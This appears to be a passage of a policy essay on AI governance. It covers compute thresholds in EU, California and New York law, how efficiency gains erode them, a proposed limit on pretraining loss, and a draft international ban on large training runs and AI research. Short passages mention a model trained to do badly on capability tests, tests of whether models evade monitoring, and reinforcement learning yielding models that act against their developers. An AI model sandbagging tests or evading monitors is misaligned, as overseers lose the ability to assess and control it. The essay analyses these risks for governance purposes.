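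In such a world, the time small developers take to catch up with the leaders would give warning, but no defence could be built in that time. Bostrom therefore considers much stronger global governance and preventive policing, including constant surveillance of everyone, though he acknowledges how badly such powers could be misused. He also suggests developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. Toner regards permanent surveillance as oppressive and likely to fail. Pilz and colleagues concede that defensive AI and monitoring of large computer clusters may not be enough if a model lets individuals cause great harm. They say governments may need ways to halt particular lines of research.

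Nobody knows whether there is a "black ball", Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and he doesn't claim to have shown that there is. The hacking models of 2026 weren't one, since software makers could fix most of the vulnerabilities the models found. Biology is a more plausible source, but attackers still need laboratories, materials and skill. As long as they do, governments can reduce the danger by controlling those things, even if the necessary knowledge is available on any gaming PC. An AGI able to do original science could remove that protection by finding a method that needs none of them.

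## Do compute thresholds in law still work as training gets cheaper?

Several governments have laws that set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on extra legal duties. Governments use these thresholds to decide which developers to watch, relying on the fact that AI models need chips. They can watch laboratories and DNA suppliers for a similar reason, since a biological weapon needs physical materials.

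### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers care about how dangerous a model is, but nobody can test a model before it exists. A developer can, however, calculate beforehand how much compute it plans to use. For example, training a network of 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ FLOP.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls training compute the most suitable measure at present for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny. Compute correlates with capability and risk, and outsiders can check how much a developer used. It can also be estimated before training, whereas test scores are available only after training and the number of users is known only after release.

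Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts almost all developers. At the 2025 rate, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $6.7 million and 10²⁶ about $67 million. A company that can pay $67 million for a training run can also afford safety tests. Compute has also tracked capability fairly well. Mertens and colleagues attributed 80% to 90% of frontier models' performance to compute.

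| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | January 2026 |
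| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours, for companies with revenue above $500 million | January 2027 |

EU law presumes that a model above the compute threshold poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the Union. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it, and can then argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria such as test results and the number of users. The compute counted toward the threshold includes fine-tuning and generating training data.

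Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a developer who modifies somebody else's model normally takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The training for s1 cost $28 and used far less compute than that.

The American figure of 10²⁶ comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order set a much lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

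### Bigger budgets push ordinary models over the line

GPT-4, released in March 2023, used roughly 2×10²⁵ FLOP in training, making it one of the largest training runs in the world at the time. At the end of that year, European negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for the AI Act. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it, and Grok 4, released a month later, used 50 times the threshold. Frontier training runs are growing about fivefold a year, so a threshold equal to the largest run is a fifth of the largest run a year later and less than a hundredth after three years.

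Small developers can now afford to train models above the EU's compute threshold. A start-up that spent $10 million and rented chips cheaply could exceed it with a model well behind the leading models.

The investor David Sacks objected in October 2026 to a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that counts models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. But according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. If so, crossing the threshold wouldn't by itself lead to a ban.

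### Better methods bring dangerous models under it

Suppose training a model with some capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, which is California's threshold. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same capability will take a hundredth as much compute in 4.2 years (2 ÷ 0.477, from the formula for a small developer's wait). The table uses the annual gains from earlier estimates, which vary widely.

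| Annual gain | Years until it takes 10²⁵ FLOP ($6.7 million) | Years until it takes 10²⁴ FLOP ($670,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 3× | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 10× | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 60× | 0.6 | 1.1 |

If training efficiency triples each year, a model as capable as one California regulates today would fall below even the EU's lower compute threshold in just over two years. If efficiency increases tenfold each year, this would take one year.

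Some models already fall below the legal thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, which roughly matched Grok 4, took only a little over half the compute of the EU's threshold. GPT-5 took roughly 6×10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

When Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a rule based only on that number could miss capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that he blamed the threshold for leaving an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

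The strongest models may still be above California's compute threshold, but not by much. In backslashN's thread, Vladimir Nesov guessed that methods discovered in 2026 give about three times as much effective compute as those behind Claude Fable 5.0. He also guessed that training that model took 3×10²⁶ FLOP. If both guesses are right, a developer with the new methods could match it with about 10²⁶ FLOP.

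Whether a compute threshold should go up or down depends on which of Toner's two aims the law has. To watch the frontier, a government should raise the threshold as growing budgets make the largest training runs larger. But to restrict a fixed capability, it has to lower the threshold every year, because better methods make that capability achievable with less compute.

### A first filter or a poor proxy?

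Heim and Koessler concede that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and in *Training Compute Thresholds* they recommend it only as an initial filter that triggers further requirements and scrutiny. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends such a two-stage system, in which compute determines which models to evaluate and the results determine what the developer may do with them. If a large model proves harmless, its developer has paid only for some tests.

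Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, longer reasoning and access to tools can all make a model much more capable with little or no extra training compute. She also objects that governments set thresholds above the training compute of almost every model then in use, without publishing evidence that danger begins there. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer for policymakers that cites her essay, acknowledges that compute is easy to apply across different systems and available early in development, but argues that these advantages don't make up for its limits as a measure of risk.

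One of Hooker's examples is Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from the previous year with 22 times as many parameters. The comparison exaggerates the problem for compute thresholds, because Llama 3 8B was trained on more data, about 15 trillion tokens to Falcon's 3.5 trillion. It took about a fifth as much compute as Falcon. But a fivefold saving in a year is enough to make a fixed threshold unreliable. Mertens and colleagues also found that compute efficiency varied 41-fold among one company's models, which is far too much for a threshold to separate safe models from dangerous ones precisely.

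Neither side thinks that compute alone should decide whether a model is safe. They disagree about how much it matters when a compute threshold misses a dangerous model. A harmless model above the threshold gets an unnecessary test, but a dangerous model below it may get no test. Thresholds are most useful for finding a new capability when it first appears, since the developers with the most compute usually reach it first. Heim and Pilz say that oversight of those developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Hooker's objection becomes much stronger once the capability spreads to cheaper models.

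### Changing the number

At 2025 prices, a $1 million training run uses 1.5×10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth of the EU's threshold and 1/67 of California's. If a start-up had a method 1,000 times as efficient as today's, the run's effective compute would be 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP, three times that of Grok 4. Even so, none of the three laws would presume that the model needed scrutiny.

The obvious fix is to update the threshold. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends that every threshold come with a way to update it, because better algorithms could greatly reduce the compute an advanced model needs. The EU AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold and lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt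 them.

To cover the start-up, regulators would have to lower the threshold to below 1.5×10²⁴ FLOP. That would also cover every academic group that spent $1 million on an ordinary model years behind the frontier. Regulators would have no reason to do this unless they already knew about the new method. They can keep up with gradual progress for a few years by revising the threshold regularly, but they can't anticipate a sudden discovery.

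A relative threshold would instead cover any run larger than, say, a tenth of the largest one so far. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would be 5×10²⁵ FLOP. If the largest run grew fivefold a year, the threshold would rise to about 6×10²⁷ in three years. Hooker proposes a similar threshold that moves with the distribution of released models. This solves the problem of ordinary models crossing the threshold, and it suits a government that wants to watch the largest projects. But the start-up would be further below the threshold every year. Even some leading models could fall below it, because several of this year's Claude models were trained with considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

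Regulators could also set the threshold in effective compute, which would put the start-up far above the line. But they would need someone to measure the efficiency gain by comparing the start-up's method with a standard one at several sizes, and researchers' estimates of the gain for the whole industry differ by more than a factor of ten. The start-up would also have to reveal its method, or at least let inspectors run it, before anyone knew that the rule applied.

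### Rules for companies instead of models

California and New York base their rules partly on the developer, since some or all of the duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. This approach makes sense for large companies, because the final training run is such a small part of their computing. A rule that applies to the whole company could cover all its models, including efficient ones below the compute threshold.

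Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer only by training, or starting to train, a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Its duties to publish reports on new models and to report critical safety incidents also cover only models above that threshold. A company could therefore publish a safety framework because of one very large model, then release several smaller, equally capable models without publishing a report on any of them.

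Lawmakers could fix this by applying the duties to every capable model a large company develops. McCandlish wants regulators to consider how fast AI is speeding up a company's research as well as what its models can do. Neither change would cover the start-up, which has little revenue, a small research budget and perhaps a dozen employees. Any rule that covered companies of that size would also cover thousands of ordinary software companies.

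### Testing what a model can do

Capability tests measure what the law is meant to control. A test of whether a model can build working attacks on a web browser gives the same result whether training cost $1 million or $500 million. If the start-up submitted its model, a good test would detect that capability.

But somebody has to know that the model exists. Testing every model would be impractical, which is why Heim and Koessler want to start with a filter that takes little effort to apply. The European Commission's power to designate models below the threshold helps, because a surprisingly good model would soon attract attention after its release. By then, though, people might have downloaded it. If the start-up kept the model to itself, the Commission might never hear of it.

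A law could require developers to test their own models and report any that scored above a set level, however little compute was used to train them. Of these rules, this would probably be the best for finding an honest start-up that hadn't realised how capable its system was, but a dishonest one could skip the test or train its model to do badly on it. Regulators usually have no independent evidence of a small training run, whereas a run with tens of thousands of chips is hard to hide from the company that rents them out.

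### Limiting pretraining loss

In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit that would automatically account for better methods. He wants developers to compare models by perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test text falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, compared with 0.904 for GPT-4o.

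Loss falls when a developer uses more compute or finds a better way to pretrain, so more efficient methods don't weaken a limit based on loss the way they weaken a compute threshold. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considers loss a much better measure than compute alone because greater compute efficiency seems to be a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed shared measures but argued that basing a limit on loss has serious drawbacks. One drawback is that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Anthropic's own models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.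 In Kaplan's view, a low loss shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but a model with a high loss may be capable too.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. It models the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, as a function of release date and the loss of the underlying pretrained model. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of the progress (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%) would have continued under a fixed limit.

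Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if closed models behave like open ones. The effect could be smaller, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports a related warning from Anthropic that companies held at the limit could use the time to find better ways to train. Ivanov points out that a slowdown of that size could still be worth having.

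Kaplan also thinks a limit would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov's remaining objection is that a developer could easily cheat by changing its training so that the measured loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable. He gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Loss depends on the logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct next token, so if that probability is zero even once, the loss is infinite. Yet the model could be extremely capable at everything else. That trick would be easy to spot, but subtler versions might work.

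Comparing companies' models by their loss is difficult even if the companies are honest. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. For example, a model with a loss of 0.9 per token and 1.3 tokens per word has a loss of 1.17 per word. A model with a loss of 0.75 per token and 1.6 tokens per word looks much better, but its loss per word is slightly higher, at 1.20. Researchers can correct for this by testing every model on the same text, as Ivanov did, and his result hardly changed when he used web text instead of code. This requires companies to give an outsider access to their pretrained models or agree on a common test.

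A limit on loss would catch the start-up if its method improved a language model's text predictions and the start-up let someone measure the loss. The loss would reflect the model's effective compute of 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP, however little the run had cost. But Pachocki's proposal is an agreement between leading developers, which a start-up wouldn't have to join. A legal limit on loss would also be harder to enforce than a compute threshold, because a cloud company can see how many chips a customer rents but not the customer's loss.

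Kaplan would combine loss with a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check the figures. For large developers, this scheme would close most of the gaps left by a limit on loss alone. It would cover the start-up only if somebody already had a reason to send auditors there. If the start-up's method, like the brain, learned mostly by acting instead of predicting text, it would have no comparable pretraining loss to report.

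## Could a cap on computing power hold without limits on research?

Today's compute thresholds only decide which developers have to report and test their models. A stricter rule would ban any training run above a set size. Better methods would undermine such a ban just as they undermine current laws, so the researchers who drafted the most detailed proposal for one also want governments to restrict AI research.

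### A ban on large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They want the ban to last until people can build such a system safely, which could take decades. They accept that governments aren't yet willing to agree to it.

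| Training run | Rule | Price at the 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to $6,700 |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and it may use only listed methods | $6,700 to $670,000 |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | Over $670,000 |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden | Over $67,000 |

These limits would apply to small developers as well as large ones. A student would need the inspectors' approval to spend $10,000 on a run, and a university group couldn't legally spend $1 million on one.

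Governments would have 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so the limit on clusters would help enforce the limit on training. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. If a country insisted on building superintelligence, the others would normally try sanctions first, but could resort to sabotage or military force.

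Governments would also prohibit or supervise research that could make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They would do the same for research on better AI chips and on ways to train outside monitored sites. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think it is necessary here because a cap that is safe today won't stay safe if efficiency triples every year. Progress can also come in sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at that rate, and another such jump might come with little warning. A different approach to AI might need so little compute that the agreement couldn't contain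 it.

They add that people learn from far less data than AI models do, which suggests that much more efficient algorithms exist, though a brain may make up for the missing data with extra computation.

A cap on compute probably wouldn't stop the research by itself. Eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue, and Barnett concluded from this that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A strict cap might even push researchers towards methods that work well in small training runs, the methods most likely to undermine the cap.

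### How far would the cap have to fall?

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, even if they later agreed that they should. One is continued progress in efficiency. As training takes less computing power, a developer could build a dangerous model on monitored chips without exceeding the cap, or on a cluster smaller than those being monitored. Governments would then have to lower the cap and monitor smaller clusters. Barnett thinks control through computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were eventually enough to train such a model.

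The draft agreement's own limits give a rough idea of how soon that could happen. Sixteen H100s can do about 96 times as many operations per second as one RTX 4090, if both use their tensor cores, special circuits for AI arithmetic that double the card's ordinary speed. If governments lowered the limit on unmonitored clusters as fast as efficiency improved, the time until it reached a single card would be:

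years = log 96 ÷ log(annual gain)

That is 6.6 years if efficiency doubles every year, 4.2 years if it triples and two years if it improves tenfold. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. However, the agreement's limits start with some margin, so a single card wouldn't necessarily be enough to train a dangerous model by then.

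Barnett rates efficiency gains, new approaches to AI, and the creation or release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, but losing track of existing chips as only "difficult". The difference makes sense, because inspectors can collect a chip but can't make people forget a published method. A dangerous model would be just as hard to take back. Its developer might need 10,000 chips or more to train it, but anyone with a copy could run it on a few, and nobody yet knows how to prove to another country that every copy has been deleted.

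Nobody can say in advance where the point of no return is, either. Barnett therefore wants governments to take cheaper steps now, such as tracking AI chips and keeping their production concentrated in a few places. These steps would make it possible to stop AI development later without stopping it now.

A cap with a large safety margin seems able to restrain AI for more than a few months without limits on research, although Barnett thinks governments would probably need some. If a dangerous model takes a hundred times the compute the cap allows, the margin lasts about four years if algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At sixtyfold a year, the highest estimate Barnett cites, it lasts just over a year. The sixtyfold rate also depends partly on copying stronger models, which nobody would be training under a cap.

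### Would a cap slow research by itself?

Forethought argues that a cap may depend less on limits to research than Scher and colleagues believe. If most improvements to algorithms raise efficiency only as training runs grow, a government that stops that growth also stops most of the gains in efficiency. If growing budgets drove much of the measured progress, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, the threefold annual gain overstates how fast algorithms would improve under a cap, and governments have less reason to ban research.

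The same reasoning counts against restricting research while training runs keep growing. Forethought discusses a plan called *AI 2040*, which would let the largest runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while slowing the search for better algorithms. Forethought doubts the plan would work, because good ideas are easier to notice in large runs. If the Transformer had not yet been invented, even a badly built one might now be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, and researchers could hardly overlook that improvement.

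But algorithms would keep improving under a cap. Patel and Han measured a 1.9-fold annual gain in runs far below the proposed limit. At that rate, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall to one gaming card in about seven years, rather than the four implied by a threefold gain. Progress under a cap might be slower still, because the developers whose methods they tested had growing budgets. Forethought's argument makes it reasonable to expect a cap to last some years longer, but not to expect it to last for decades.

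### If someone finds a much cheaper method

A sudden discovery could make the cap useless, regardless of how past improvements worked. Byrnes's guess for training an AGI with a brain-like method comes to about 2×10²² FLOP, a fiftieth of the cap. Even if the first version needed ten times as much, it would still be under the cap. Governments would have no reason to lower the cap in time unless they already knew about the method.

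Limits on research would matter most in this case, but they would also be hardest to enforce. Scher and colleagues admit that work on an alternative kind of AI might involve only a few people using commonly available hardware.

A ban could still slow the spread of a discovery, especially if academics or hobbyists make it, as Byrnes expects. *Why a research ban?*, a page on the companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, defends a ban on publishing better algorithms and includes a guess that it would deter 99.9% of people and nearly all companies. Most academics probably would obey, since they depend on public funding and need to publish under their own names. A ban would do less to stop a determined individual, or a government that wanted the method for itself.

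### Freedom of inquiry

In the United States, a research ban would conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that this protection covers academic AI research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. If the government classified AI research and stopped people from publishing it, courts would treat this as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional. To justify one, the government must show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

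The US government has used the courts to block publication of technical information at least once. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published information on the subject, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it. Mark and Scher expect a ban on AI research to be harder to defend, because everyone knew what nuclear bombs could do, whereas the danger from superintelligence is still a prediction. The case also shows that a court order achieves little once the same information is available elsewhere.

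There are other precedents. American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret by default since 1946, even when a private citizen comes up with it. Until 1996 the government controlled encryption software as a military technology. Biologists restricted some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA after a conference at Asilomar in 1975. Scher and colleagues cite precedents like these to show that governments and scientists can adopt such rules, not that the rules would work for AI.

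AI research would also be harder than bomb design to divide into safe and dangerous parts. A better optimizer for a medical model may also make a chatbot cheaper to train, and its inventor may not know this when the project begins. To be safe, officials would have to forbid a lot of harmless work. A government could also use the necessary monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, as Scher (2026) warns in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*.

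### Could rival countries check on each other?

Neither the United States nor China would stop its own research if it thought the other was continuing in secret. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds workable ways for countries to verify agreements on AI. But limits on research are harder to verify than limits on large training runs, because research uses fewer chips and shows few other outward signs. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best way to find secret projects, with automated checks for companies that declare their work. Some of the checks still need years of development, and he is unsure how easy verification would be.

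The small number of leading researchers makes the task easier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and cite a common belief that only a few hundred of them are critical. Governments could interview many of these people and track where they work. Governments could also pay researchers to do something else, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for Soviet weapons scientists.

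Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. In Cotra's simple model of research, a tenth of the labour would produce about a third of the progress, and a hundredth would produce a tenth. If efficiency would otherwise triple every year, the limit on unmonitored clusters would fall to one gaming card in 4.2 years without a ban, in 13 years with a tenth of the labour, and in 42 years with a hundredth. A ban could therefore add about nine years to the life of a cap even if a tenth of the research effort continued.

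That calculation assumes that people do the research. Once AI systems can do it, anyone with a good enough model and some chips can replace the missing researchers. Governments would have to find these systems before they could monitor them, but Scher notes that monitoring them closely would at least not raise the objections that monitoring people would.

In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it unclear whether existing models could do much to help create superintelligence. Since then, the downloadable model Kimi K3 has closed about half the gap to the human record in the speedrun experiment. This is far from inventing a new kind of AI, but a ban that began now would have to deal with models that can help with research and that nobody can withdraw.

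Many people inside the companies share the concern. IFP, an American think tank, reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement on automated research in July 2026. They asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" this research, or slow it down, through international coordination, which is much less than asking for a ban. According to Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, the signatories included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

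### Critics who reject a ban

Some critics think a ban would make AI more dangerous. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI safety research can't flourish while research on making AI more capable is on hold, because the two are almost inseparable. It points out that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and spent their time on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments.

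A ban today wouldn't put them back in that position. They could still study existing models, which are far more capable than anything available before 2020, and the draft agreement allows exceptions for safety evaluations. The objection is stronger for a long ban. If the hardest safety problems appear only in more capable systems, researchers could spend decades on models that don't have them.

Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* argues that bans hold back open research in democracies and leave development to the worst actors. It calls for faster development instead, so that a well-behaved superintelligence can detect and stop dangerous ones. The objection about bad actors is strong if one country stops alone but weaker if both leading powers enforce an agreement, though a secret government project would remain a threat. The proposed remedy also depends on developers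 knowing how to make a superintelligence behave well, and Scher and colleagues want a ban because they think nobody knows how.

### Three policies compared

Suppose a model with a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and society needs five years to build defences against it. Governments could impose a permanent cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, impose the same cap for five years while they prepare, or spend the money on defences instead. None of these policies restricts research. The table assumes that a cap doesn't change the pace of progress, and that governments can keep lowering the cap until enforcing it would require monitoring individual gaming cards.

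| Policy | Efficiency doubles every year | Efficiency improves tenfold every year | One discovery improves efficiency a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent cap | Works for 6.6 years, or 13 if governments keep lowering it | Works for 2 years, or 4 if governments keep lowering it | Fails at once |
| Five-year cap while building defences | Defences are ready 1.6 years before the cap fails | Even a falling cap fails a year before defences are ready | Up to five years without full defences |
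| Defences only | Large companies can train the model now, and a start-up with $10 million can in 2.7 years | Large companies can train it now, and the start-up can in 10 months | Anyone who has the method and $67,000 can train it |

If progress is slow, the temporary cap works best. It keeps the capability from everyone until the defences are ready, and people give up larger models for only five years. Ending the cap would be risky, though, because methods would by then be 32 times as efficient and companies could immediately use them on their largest clusters. The defences would have to withstand much more than the capability that governments had originally worried about.

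Limits on research would help most if algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, when even a falling cap fails a year too early. If the limits cut research labour to a tenth, Cotra's model implies that efficiency would grow only about twofold a year. The five-year plan would then work about as well as it does with slow progress. Forethought's argument suggests that progress may slow under a cap even if research stays legal.

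Neither cap helps against a sudden discovery. Defences such as checks on DNA orders would help to the extent that they were already in place. Scher and colleagues doubt that such defences would be enough. Attack may always take fewer resources than defence in some fields, and attackers may have an early advantage even where defenders eventually win. Superintelligence might also create kinds of weapons that nobody has prepared for.

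Preparation is therefore worthwhile with or without a cap, at least against people who misuse AI. It offers much less protection against an AGI that nobody controls, a danger Toner excludes from her case for adaptation. A temporary cap helps with that danger only if researchers use the time to learn how to control such a system. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. If the work took decades, a cap without limits on research probably wouldn't last long enough, because it would fail after about 13 years even if efficiency only doubled each year.
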